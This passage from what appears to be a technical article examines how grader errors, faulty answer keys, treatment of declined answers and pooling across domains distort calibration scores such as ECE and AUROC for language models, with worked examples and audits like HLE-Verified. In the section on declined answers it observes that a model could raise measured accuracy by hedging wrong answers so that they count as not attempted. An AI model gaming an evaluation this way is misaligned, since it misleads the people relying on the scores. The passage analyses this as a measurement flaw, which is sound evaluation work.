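| Familiar | Y | 0.90 | 0.815 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Familiar | Z | 0.86 | 0.781 | 0.08 | 0.039 |
| Unfamiliar | X | 0.40 | 0.390 | 0 | 0.010 |
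| Unfamiliar | Y | 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| Unfamiliar | Z | 0.40 | 0.390 | 0.30 | 0.310 |

In the familiar domain, Z appears better calibrated than Y, even though Y is perfectly calibrated. Z is underconfident when it gives a confidence of 0.9, because its true accuracy on those answers is 0.975. The grader's mistakes lower its measured accuracy to 0.879, which happens to be closer to 0.9.

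A grader's overall accuracy isn't enough to predict these distortions. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a commercial model was 74.9% accurate on one dataset when judging whether answers fitted a given text. If half the answers were correct, a grader could reach 75% by accepting all the correct answers and half the wrong ones (s = 1, f = 0.5), or by accepting three quarters of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones (s = 0.75, f = 0.25). The tested model's measured accuracy would be 0.75 with the first grader and 0.50 with the second. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate whenever the tested model is usually right, even if the judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

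### AUROC under wrong labels

AUROC compares a random answer labelled right with a random answer labelled wrong. Let π be the share of truly wrong answers among those labelled right, and ρ the share of truly right answers among those labelled wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, there are four cases:

- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − π)(1 − ρ). The answer labelled right has the higher confidence with a chance equal to the true AUROC.
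- Both answers are truly right, with probability (1 − π)ρ. The chance is 0.5.
- Both answers are truly wrong, with probability π(1 − ρ). The chance is again 0.5.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability πρ. The chance is 1 minus the true AUROC.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − π − ρ) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The shares π and ρ depend on accuracy even when *s* and *f* do not. Suppose the grader flips 10% of all labels at random, so that *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and the true AUROC is 0.80. At 50% accuracy, π and ρ are both 0.10, and the measured AUROC is 0.74. At 90% accuracy, the grader rejects 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones out of every 100, so half the answers labelled wrong are right, and the measured AUROC is 0.65.

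With the grader from the table, Z's AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.73 in the familiar domain and from 0.71 to 0.68 in the unfamiliar one, so the difference between the domains shrinks from 0.17 to 0.05.

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler formula, AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, for labels flipped at random with probability *p*. For the example above, it gives 0.74 at any accuracy. The formula requires truly right and truly wrong answers to be equally common. In their appendix, they state a "class balance assumption", which they describe as being able to sample from either class at will. That is not quite enough, because sampling equally from the answers labelled right and wrong does not make the labels in both groups equally reliable.

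This condition often fails in their own experiments. They list an accuracy of 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B on SQuAD, a reading test. At that accuracy, randomly flipping 10% of the labels would reduce an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.58. The appendix has a more general formula that counts the flipped labels in each class separately. It agrees with the one derived here if we define the classes by the recorded labels.

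### Choosing and averaging graders

Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much real graders disagree. On two reading tests, CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings of uncertainty methods differed mainly by whether the grader was a language model or a rule based on word overlap. Part of the disagreement came from how the standard code for two of these rules handles short answers. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words and BLEU compares sequences of up to four, and the code returns a score of zero if either answer has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these sets have one or two words, so even an identical answer can score zero.

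Such disagreement allowed Ielanskyi and colleagues to improve an uncertainty measure's rank by choosing a favourable grader. With that choice, 13 of the 14 measures reached the top three more often than under the average of several judges, and the average increase across all 14 was 17 percentage points. Perplexity reached the top three in 44.4% of cases, up from 12.5%, and answer length, which involves no estimate of uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56%. The averaged verdicts also came from models, so these figures measure how much the choice of grader can change the results but not how far it moves them from the truth.

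When a language model judges the answers, its grades vary with the choice of model, the prompt and chance. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which corresponds to an interval of about ±0.08. Differences between methods are often no larger than that. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore calculate AUROC separately for each of several judges and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

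Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the result more stable but leaves it biased towards 0.5. If every judge flips 10% of labels at random, each one's AUROC in the 90%-accurate domain is about 0.65, and so is their average. A majority vote instead corrects some labels before the AUROC is calculated. With three judges who make independent mistakes, only 2.8% of the majority labels would be wrong, and the measured AUROC would be 0.74. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and neither method helps if they all favour the same kind of answer.

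Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests, where possible. This removes the need for a judge, but a model's calibration on code can't be used to predict its calibration on trivia.

### Wrong answer keys

Judges can also disagree because the reference answer is faulty. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. For a question about the actor who played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, the accepted answers included "County of Sutherland" and other names for the Scottish county. The reference answer to a question about margays and caracals was "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat".

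A wrong key has the same effect as a grader that rejects correct answers. If the key is wrong for a share *k* of open-ended questions, then *s* = 1 − *k*, while *f* stays near zero because a mistaken model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is always right and fully confident would have a measured accuracy of 1 − *k* and an ECE of *k*. The distortion grows with true accuracy, as it does with a strict matching rule, so faulty keys matter more as models improve.

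Difficult benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys, because keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps the ones with wrong keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 90% of the others correctly. If the developers discard every question on which the model matches the key, 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%.

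Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which its developers had filtered in this way. Outside experts assessed each question, answer and explanation, several models made eight attempts at the question, and internal reviewers made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections to the repairable questions, and another group of experts chose between the corrections or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

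Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scoring, so the total does not amount to a 46% error rate. Zhai and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

The table below covers only text questions whose wording or answer changed. Each cell gives the percentages before and after the repair. Calibration error is root-mean-square, as in the benchmark.

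| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 / 50.2 | 59 / 27 | 79 / 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4 / 52.5 | 63 / 28 | 77 / 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9 / 47.5 | 70 / 28 | 78 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 / 48.2 | 70 / 39 | 84 / 87 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2 / 48.5 | 79 / 44 | 93 / 92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0 / 48.9 | 74 / 45 | 93 / 94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3 / 43.1 | 83 / 47 | 91 / 90 |

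Calibration error fell by 29 to 42 points, but the sum of calibration error and accuracy changed by at most about 3 points. So the models were probably about as confident as before, and looked better calibrated because more of their answers counted as right. The repair also changed some comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same calibration error on the old questions, but DeepSeek's was 11 points lower on the new ones.

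On the full benchmark, where most questions stayed the same, calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped flag questions and propose corrected answers, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Some repairs also changed the question itself. On questions with faulty wording, the models' mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair, so some of the flaws had apparently lowered their confidence.

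We can't determine the error rate in each subject from the audit. Among the questions that failed the first check, experts judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide whether the answer was right for about two thirds to three quarters of such questions. Those subjects may have few proven errors only because their answers are hard to verify.

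Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) did a similar review of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they compared the answers with web sources and removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This 12% isn't an error rate for the original set either, because the team corrected some wrong answers instead of removing the questions, and had already favoured questions that three leading models missed, which are more likely to have faulty keys.

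The original grader also rejected numeric answers that were very close to a correct key. For example, it rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key gave 2,111,578. Adding an acceptable range to numeric answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. This change would raise scores more in a domain where many answers are statistics than in one where most are names.

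Errors also pass from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro reappear in later test sets, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question. If a model appears overconfident in a subject on two such sets, their agreement is weak evidence that it is, because both may contain the same wrong keys.

Checking a few rejected answers by hand gives a rough estimate of how much grading errors affect AUROC. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a check of 20 mathematics answers from a dataset of supposedly incorrect answers, and 8 of the 20 were correct. This puts ρ at 0.40, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.61. If no wrong answers were marked correct, a ρ of 0.40 would reduce a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.68.

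### Declined, unreadable and partly correct answers

The SimpleQA grader labels a response "not attempted", rather than correct or incorrect, when the model declines to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, but 54.1% of those it attempted. GPT-4o attempted 97.0%, and answered 34.4% of all questions and 35.5% of attempted questions correctly. GPT-4o therefore scores much higher than Claude Opus 4 if declined questions count as wrong, but much lower if they are excluded.

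Haas and colleagues did not collect the models' confidence, but we can work out what would happen to ECE if both models had given 90% confidence on every question they attempted.

| Treatment of declined questions | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.359 | 0.545 |
| Wrong, with confidence 0 | 0.127 | 0.529 |
| Wrong, with confidence 0.9 | 0.708 | 0.556 |

The scoring in the last row can occur in practice, because a program that fills in a default for missing confidence does much the same. How declined questions are treated also affects AUROC. If they were left out, AUROC would be 0.50 for both models, because every attempted answer has the same confidence. If they were counted as wrong at confidence 0, it would be 0.90 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.52 for GPT-4o.

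Counting a refusal as zero confidence is reasonable when the score should reward a model for declining questions it can't answer correctly. But a model that declines every question then gets a perfect ECE and Brier score, so evaluations have to report the share of questions attempted alongside both scores.

Leaving out declined questions also makes accuracy look more similar across domains, since models tend to decline the questions they would get wrong. If Z declined whenever its confidence was 0.5, its accuracy on the rest would be 0.975 in the familiar domain and 0.60 in the unfamiliar one. The difference would shrink from 46 points to 37.5 without any change in Z's knowledge.

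Whether a grader marks an answer incorrect or not attempted can depend on its phrasing. Under the grading instructions of Haas and colleagues, if a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters, the answer "Malia" is incorrect, but an answer that gives Malia and admits to being unsure of the other name counts as not attempted. Similarly, "100k" is incorrect when the acceptable range starts at 118,000, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. If researchers then exclude unattempted questions, a model can raise its measured accuracy by hedging its wrong answers.

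Graders also need a rule for partly correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each ask for two names, always with confidence 0.8, and gets both names right on 50, one on 30 and neither on 20. Its ECE is 0.30 if half-right answers count as wrong, 0 if they count as right, and 0.15 if they earn half a point. With half points, the prompt has to ask the model to state its expected grade instead of its chance of being correct. Questions with several parts are more common in some subjects than in others, so the same rule can favour some domains over others.

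Sometimes the grading program can't extract an answer or a confidence from a response. Some of these responses only have a formatting mistake, and a person can often recover the answer. Others break off because the model reached its length limit, which is more likely on hard questions, so dropping them would raise accuracy most in the hardest domain. But counting all unreadable responses as wrong penalises a model for correct answers that are badly formatted.

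### Correcting scores with a human-graded sample

If we know *s* and *f*, we can recover the true accuracy by solving the formula for *a*:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

For the grader in the first example, (0.815 − 0.05)/0.85 recovers the true accuracy of 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. To estimate *s* and *f*, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The estimate of *s* is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepted, and the estimate of *f* is the share of truly wrong answers that it accepted.

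The human graders have to check answers against the evidence. If they only compare the answers with the same faulty key, they will repeat its errors, and the correction won't remove them.

Estimating *s* and *f* from a sample adds uncertainty. With n answers graded by the judge alone, and n₁ truly correct and n₀ truly wrong answers in the human sample, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

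[m(1 − m)/n + a² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

where m is measured accuracy. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term, so, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also points out, it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the human sample.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers in each of two domains, and people grade a separate random sample of 200 in each. The table compares the corrected accuracy with the accuracy estimated from the 200 human verdicts alone.

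| True accuracy | Judge alone | 95% interval, corrected | 95% interval, human verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.815 | ±0.056 | ±0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.305 | ±0.052 | ±0.064 |

The human verdicts are more precise without the judge in the easy domain, but the judge helps in the hard domain. Lee and colleagues derive when a judge helps in general, and find that it is most useful when accuracy is near 50% and the judge's error rates are low. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, was good enough to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

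In simulations with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the usual 95% interval around the judge's uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

A researcher can narrow the interval by choosing which answers people grade. Lee and colleagues suggest that people first grade about ten correct and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates, then grade more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For the grader in the table, their rule gives about six correct answers for every wrong one in the easy domain, and about 1.6 wrong answers for every correct one in the hard domain.

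Their correction stays valid when accuracy differs between the human sample and the test set, as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both. Several alternatives, including prediction-powered inference, become biased in that case. But *s* and *f* often change with the subject, so people need to grade a sample in each domain instead of reusing estimates from another. For example, the mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested missed far more correct answers on some question sets than on others.

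The same estimates can correct the calibration scores:

- For ECE, we apply the accuracy correction within each confidence group. For the 80 familiar answers that Z gave with confidence 0.9, this turns a measured accuracy of 0.879 back into 0.975. In small groups the corrected accuracy is noisy and may even exceed 1.
- The Brier loss (c − z)² equals c² + z(1 − 2c) when z is 0 or 1. We can replace z with (v − f)/(s − f), where v is 1 if the judge accepted the answer and 0 if not, and the average will be right.
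- For AUROC, we divide the measured distance from 0.5 by 1 − π − ρ. For Z in the familiar domain this factor is about 0.60, so the correction also makes the sampling error about 1.7 times as large.

All three corrections assume that *s* and *f* are the same at every confidence level. A judge that can be swayed by a confident tone would break this assumption. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer but also 20% of the wrong answers that Z gave with confidence 0.9 in the unfamiliar domain. It would pass 34 of the 50 answers in that confidence group instead of 30, and Z's overconfidence there would appear to be 0.22 instead of 0.30. To detect this, people need to grade enough answers at both high and low confidence to estimate *s* and *f* separately at each level.

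## Pooling and averaging over domains

Even when every label is correct, the score for a whole benchmark can differ greatly from the scores for its domains. Suppose a benchmark has 100 geography questions and 100 law questions, and two models each get 90 of the geography questions and 40 of the law questions right. One model, which we call the constant model, gives every answer a confidence of 0.65. The other, the domain-aware model, gives geography answers 0.9 and law answers 0.4.

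| Model | Score | Geography | Law | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ECE | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Constant | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Domain-aware | ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain-aware | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The constant model is underconfident by 0.25 in geography and overconfident by 0.25 in law. Its accuracy over all 200 questions is 0.65, which equals its confidence, so pooling hides both errors. The domain-aware model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.77.

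### How pooling changes ECE and AUROC

Within each confidence group, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the domains' gaps, so overconfidence in one domain can cancel underconfidence in another. If the pooled data and each domain use the same groups, pooled ECE is therefore never higher than the average of the domains' ECEs weighted by their numbers of questions. When we pool the familiar and unfamiliar domains, Z's ECE is 0.13, but its two domain ECEs average 0.19. X and Y have no errors that cancel, so their ECEs are 0.15 and 0.05 either way. Z therefore looks better calibrated than X on the pooled score but worse on the average.

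A model can be better calibrated than another in every domain but worse calibrated when the domains are pooled. If a third model had the same accuracies but gave 0.95 to its geography answers and 0.45 to its law answers, its ECE would be 0.05 in each subject and 0.05 pooled. The constant model's ECE is 0.25 in each subject but 0 pooled. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

AUROC changes because pooling adds pairs of answers from different domains. The domain-aware model has 130 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. In 3,300 of them, both answers come from the same domain and have the same confidence. In 5,400, the correct answer is from geography and the wrong one is from law, and the correct answer has the higher confidence. In the other 400, the domains are reversed and the correct answer has the lower confidence. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC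 of 7,050 out of 9,100, or 0.77.

Pooling can also make good discrimination look poor. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to its correct geography answers and 0.6 to its wrong ones, but 0.9 to its correct law answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. AUROC is 1 within each subject, but pooling the subjects lowers it to 0.41 because the model is more confident in the subject where it is less accurate.

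These cross-domain pairs make up a larger share of all pairs when a benchmark has more domains. With 57 subjects of equal size and accuracy, 98% of the pairs would combine answers from different subjects.

### When the pooled score is the right one

The pooled AUROC of 0.77 fairly describes the domain-aware model for someone whose questions are half geography and half law. If this person has time to check 100 of the 200 answers, checking those with confidence 0.4 will find 60 of the 70 mistakes. With the constant model, checking 100 answers at random would find about 35. Giving lower confidence in subjects where the model is less accurate is a real ability, and it's especially useful in an automated system that receives questions without subject labels.

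Someone who asks only law questions gets no such help, because every answer has confidence 0.4.

One set of scores generally can't be calibrated to several different populations at once, so Cruz and colleagues describe the intended population in their prompts. They also give a stricter condition, which requires that in every group, a share *c* of the answers with confidence *c* are correct. The domain-aware model meets this condition for geography and law. The constant model is calibrated only for an equal mixture of the two, so its pooled ECE of 0 would rise to 0.20 if 90% of the questions were about law.

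### Evidence from language models

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) looked for hidden errors of this kind by calculating the ECE of LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU and on all of them combined. The combined ECE was lower than that of most subjects. In an example with five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology was 250% higher, or about 0.07. Li and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in some subjects offsets underconfidence in others.

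This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because small samples raise ECE. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in all 57 subjects, with confidence near 0.5 and 100 questions per subject. With ten equal-count bins, chance alone would give an average ECE of about 0.12 per subject but about 0.02 for the 5,700 questions combined. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU's small samples can make calibration curves jagged. They report the same pattern on XNLI, a larger set in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

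Michael and colleagues found opposite errors in newer models too, on logical reasoning and science questions. The models they tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also tended to be overconfident when judging whether supplied answers were true or invented.

Researchers may not know in advance which groups of questions to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a small network to place questions close together if a model made similar calibration errors on them. They then averaged *z* − *c*, the outcome minus the confidence, over neighbouring questions. The model is overconfident in regions where this average is negative and underconfident where it is positive. They chose the regions without using the test questions' labels.

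The method was applied to 12 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) on four datasets, giving 48 combinations. In 18 of these, calibration error in the worse of the two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18 cases, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average. The variation between regions grew with model size in several model families.

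Scoring by named domain can also hide errors. One of the four datasets records which of two responses people preferred, and it has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored Qwen3-8B on each part separately, but the learned regions revealed larger, opposing errors that those scores did not show.

A similar problem arises when a program predicts early on whether an AI agent will complete its task. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that correcting for how often success and failure occurred reduced the pooled gap for predictions of failure from 0.106 to 0.042. The pooled gap for predictions of success was 0.017 after the correction. However, three individual combinations of target and prediction type still had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142, and the largest individual errors hardly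 changed.

### A precedent in weather forecasting

Meteorologists had the same problem when they combined forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather is unpredictable from day to day. The best possible forecast for each island is that island's long-run average, so a skill score should be zero. Yet when they pooled the islands, the Brier skill score and the AUROC both indicated skill, and this apparent skill increased with the difference between the two climates.

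For example, suppose the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and forecasters always state these percentages. Their average Brier score is 0.13. The pooled reference forecast is 50% everywhere and scores 0.25, so the forecasters' skill is about 0.47. Their pooled AUROC is 0.84. These forecasters are like the domain-aware model because they know only which island they are on.

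Pooling also gives more weight to places where the outcome is more uncertain. In another simulation, forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other. Hamill and Juras scored them with the equitable threat score, which is the share of hits among all days when an event was forecast or occurred, adjusted for hits expected by chance. As the event's frequency on the island with good forecasts went from 3% to 26% of days, the combined score rose from 0.19 to 0.50. The score on that island rose only from 0.42 to 0.53, and the other island's score stayed near zero.

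To correct this, they calculate the score separately within each group of places with a similar climate, then average the results, weighted by the number of forecasts. They tried this on 25 winters of real rainfall forecasts for the United States. The pooled threat score for more than 5 mm of rain was 0.415. When they divided the locations into six groups by how often it rained that much, the average was about 0.28.

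The overall Brier skill score depends on whether we calculate skill within each domain and then average, or combine the domains' scores first. Suppose a model has a skill of 0.5 in law and 0 in geography, with the same accuracies as before. The simple average is 0.25. If we instead add up the Brier scores and the reference scores before dividing, skill is 0.36, because law has the larger reference score (0.24 against 0.09) and so gets more weight. Both methods correctly give the domain-aware model a skill of 0, while full pooling gives it 0.27.

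Hamill and Juras also suggest choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. A researcher can't redefine a correct answer in this way, but can still score each domain separately. Scores from small groups are noisy, though, and a few extreme values can distort their average.

They also advise checking that a forecast without skill gets a score of zero. For a language model, we can replace each confidence with the model's accuracy in that domain and recalculate the pooled AUROC. For Z, this gives 0.75, compared with its actual pooled AUROC of 0.78. A model that could only recognise the domain would score almost as well as Z, even though Z also separates right from wrong answers within both domains.

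### Choosing the weights

A researcher who wants one number can pool all the answers, average the domains weighted by number of questions, average them with equal weights, or report the worst domain. The choice can change which model ranks best. Suppose the unfamiliar domain had 900 questions instead of 100, with every model's confidence and accuracy distributed as before. The table gives the ECE for the resulting set of 1,000 questions.

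| Summary | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Weighted by questions | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Equal weight per domain | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Worst domain | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

X is best on the two summaries that depend on the number of questions, and Y is best on the other two. If *w* is the share of familiar questions, X has a pooled ECE of 0.30*w* and Y has one of 0.10(1 − *w*), so X's is lower when *w* is below 0.25 and Y's is lower when *w* is above 0.25. Adding or removing questions can therefore change which model ranks first, even if neither model behaves differently in either domain.

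Weighting each domain by its number of questions makes sense if the benchmark has the same mix of subjects as the questions people will ask, but the mix often reflects which questions were easy to collect. After cleaning their data, Michael and colleagues had 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions and 86 logical reasoning questions, so trivia would count 29 times as much as logic. If a researcher knows how often users ask about each subject, those shares make better weights.

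Equal weights keep a large domain from dominating the average, but they give a noisy score from 86 questions as much influence as one from 2,503. They also make the average depend on how the benchmark is divided into domains. If a benchmark splits mathematics into five subjects and keeps law as one, mathematics gets five times the weight of law.

The worst-domain score is useful to someone who may ask all their questions in a single subject. However, it tends to select a domain where chance has inflated the measured error. In the example of a perfectly calibrated model with 57 subjects and 100 questions in each, the highest ECE would be about 0.2. A researcher should therefore set a minimum number of questions per domain, or use half the questions to identify the worst domain and the other half to score it.

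The weights can also affect practical decisions, such as how high a model's confidence must be before a user accepts its answer. Li and colleagues looked for a confidence cut-off above which LLaMA-65B would be right at least 95% of the time, then tested it on random mixtures of MMLU subjects. A cut-off based on the pooled answers met the target in 57% of the mixtures and kept 36% of the correct answers. One based on an equal-weight average of the subjects met it in 99% of them but kept only 2% of the correct answers.

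### Recalibration in a different domain

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence using graded answers. Recalibrating the constant model on geography and law together changes nothing, because its pooled ECE is already 0. Recalibrating it on each subject separately changes its confidence to 0.9 in geography and 0.4 in law. This turns it into the domain-aware model and raises its pooled AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77, although its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

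Recalibrating each domain separately normally requires graded answers from all of them. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by training another language model to infer the correction from the questions. This second model took 20 ungraded questions from a mixture of subjects and predicted how accurate the main model would be above each confidence level. The table gives the ECE on test mixtures. The last row uses graded answers from the mixture itself, so it shows the best result they could expect.

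| Correction | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One correction from pooled answers | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| Predicted from 20 questions | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| From the mixture's own answers | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The pooled correction made PaLM2-Large's calibration worse on MMLU. The predicted correction was better in all three columns but remained far from the best possible result. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a related problem with newer models. Standard corrections fitted to all the questions lowered overall calibration error but often raised it on questions where the model was already well calibrated.

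Whether a correction learned in one domain helps in another depends on the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) in each domain. Suppose the correction subtracts the source domain's gap from the model's confidence in the target domain. If the source gap is 0.18 and the target gap is 0.33, a gap of 0.15 remains. With the domains swapped, subtracting 0.33 from a gap of 0.18 leaves the model underconfident by 0.15, only a small improvement. The correction shrinks the target gap only if both gaps have the same sign and the source gap is less than twice the size of the target gap.

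Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested such transfers between MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. They used five open models, including Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each dataset, they fitted a correction called Platt scaling on the first 30% of the questions:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1, and *w* and *b* are fitted to the graded answers. Another model then rewrote each answer with hedging phrases to match the corrected confidence, and three models rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues calculated a version of ECE from these ratings.

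The table gives approximate average ECEs, calculated from the published reductions, when the original confidence came from agreement among 20 answers.

| Correction learned on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The pattern fits the signed gaps. Agreement-based confidence was about 0.33 too high on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and corrections transferred well between them. On MMLU it was only 0.18 too high, so the correction learned there was too weak for the other two. The same comparison isn't possible for corrections tested on MMLU, because the published results imply that the error before correction differed between them, from roughly 0.18 to 0.33.

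On TruthfulQA, the correction learned on SQuAD 2.0 did slightly better than the one learned on TruthfulQA itself. Yeh and colleagues attribute such cases to weak overconfidence in the target domain, which leaves little to learn a correction from, but here the overconfidence was equally large on both datasets. The difference between the two corrections is under 0.02 and may come from the rewriting step or from chance.

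Average confidence exceeded accuracy on all three datasets, so the experiment did not test transfer from an overconfident domain to an underconfident one. Such transfer can worsen calibration. Subtracting 0.3 from Z's confidence calibrates it in the unfamiliar domain but would raise its ECE in the familiar one from 0.08 to 0.34.

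## Comparing models at equal accuracy

Scoring each domain separately keeps errors in one from hiding errors in another, but two models can still differ in accuracy within a domain. In the unfamiliar domain, Y is right on 80 of 100 questions and Z on 40. Y has the lower ECE, 0.10 against 0.30, partly because it is more accurate. Yang and colleagues propose Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), a set of three procedures for removing the effect of accuracy from the comparison.

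### Three ways to match accuracy

The first procedure keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference in ECE must come from their confidence.

Suppose Y is right on all 40 questions that Z gets right, and both are wrong on another 20. On these 60 questions, both have an accuracy of 0.67. Y's confidence is always 0.9, so its ECE is 0.23. Z's ECE depends on which of its mistakes remain. If it gave 5 of the 20 shared mistakes a confidence of 0.9 and the other 15 a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is about 0.07. Z now looks better calibrated than Y, even though Y had the better ECE before accuracy was made equal. Yang and colleagues call this a ranking reversal.

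This procedure also allows a simpler comparison on the 20 questions that neither model could answer. Y's confidence on these was 0.9 and Z's averaged 0.6, so Y was more overconfident.

The second procedure keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. Let a_A be the accuracy of the more accurate model and a_B that of the other. The more accurate model's answers get the weights

- a_B / a_A for a right answer
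- (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A) for a wrong answer

Counting each of Y's right answers 0.5 times and each wrong one 3 times lowers its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40, the same as Z's. The 80 right answers have a total weight of 40 and the 20 wrong ones 60. Y's weighted ECE is 0.50, while Z's stays at 0.30, so the ranking reverses again. Because the 20 wrong answers have most of the weight, the result is only about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted answers.

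In the third procedure, both models rate the same candidate answers, so the share of correct candidates is the same for both. Suppose one model answers "George Eliot" to the *Middlemarch* question and the other answers "George Sand". Each model then assigns a probability to each name being correct. If the first gives 0.9 to Eliot and 0.1 to Sand, its Brier score on this pair is 0.01. If the second gives 0.4 to Eliot and 0.8 to Sand, its score is 0.50. The ratings can also show whether a model favours its own answers. However, a model could be well calibrated when judging answers but not when producing them, or the reverse.

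Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default because it uses all the answers. They treat the shared-outcome procedure as a check on reweighting and the shared candidates as a diagnostic.

### How often rankings reverse

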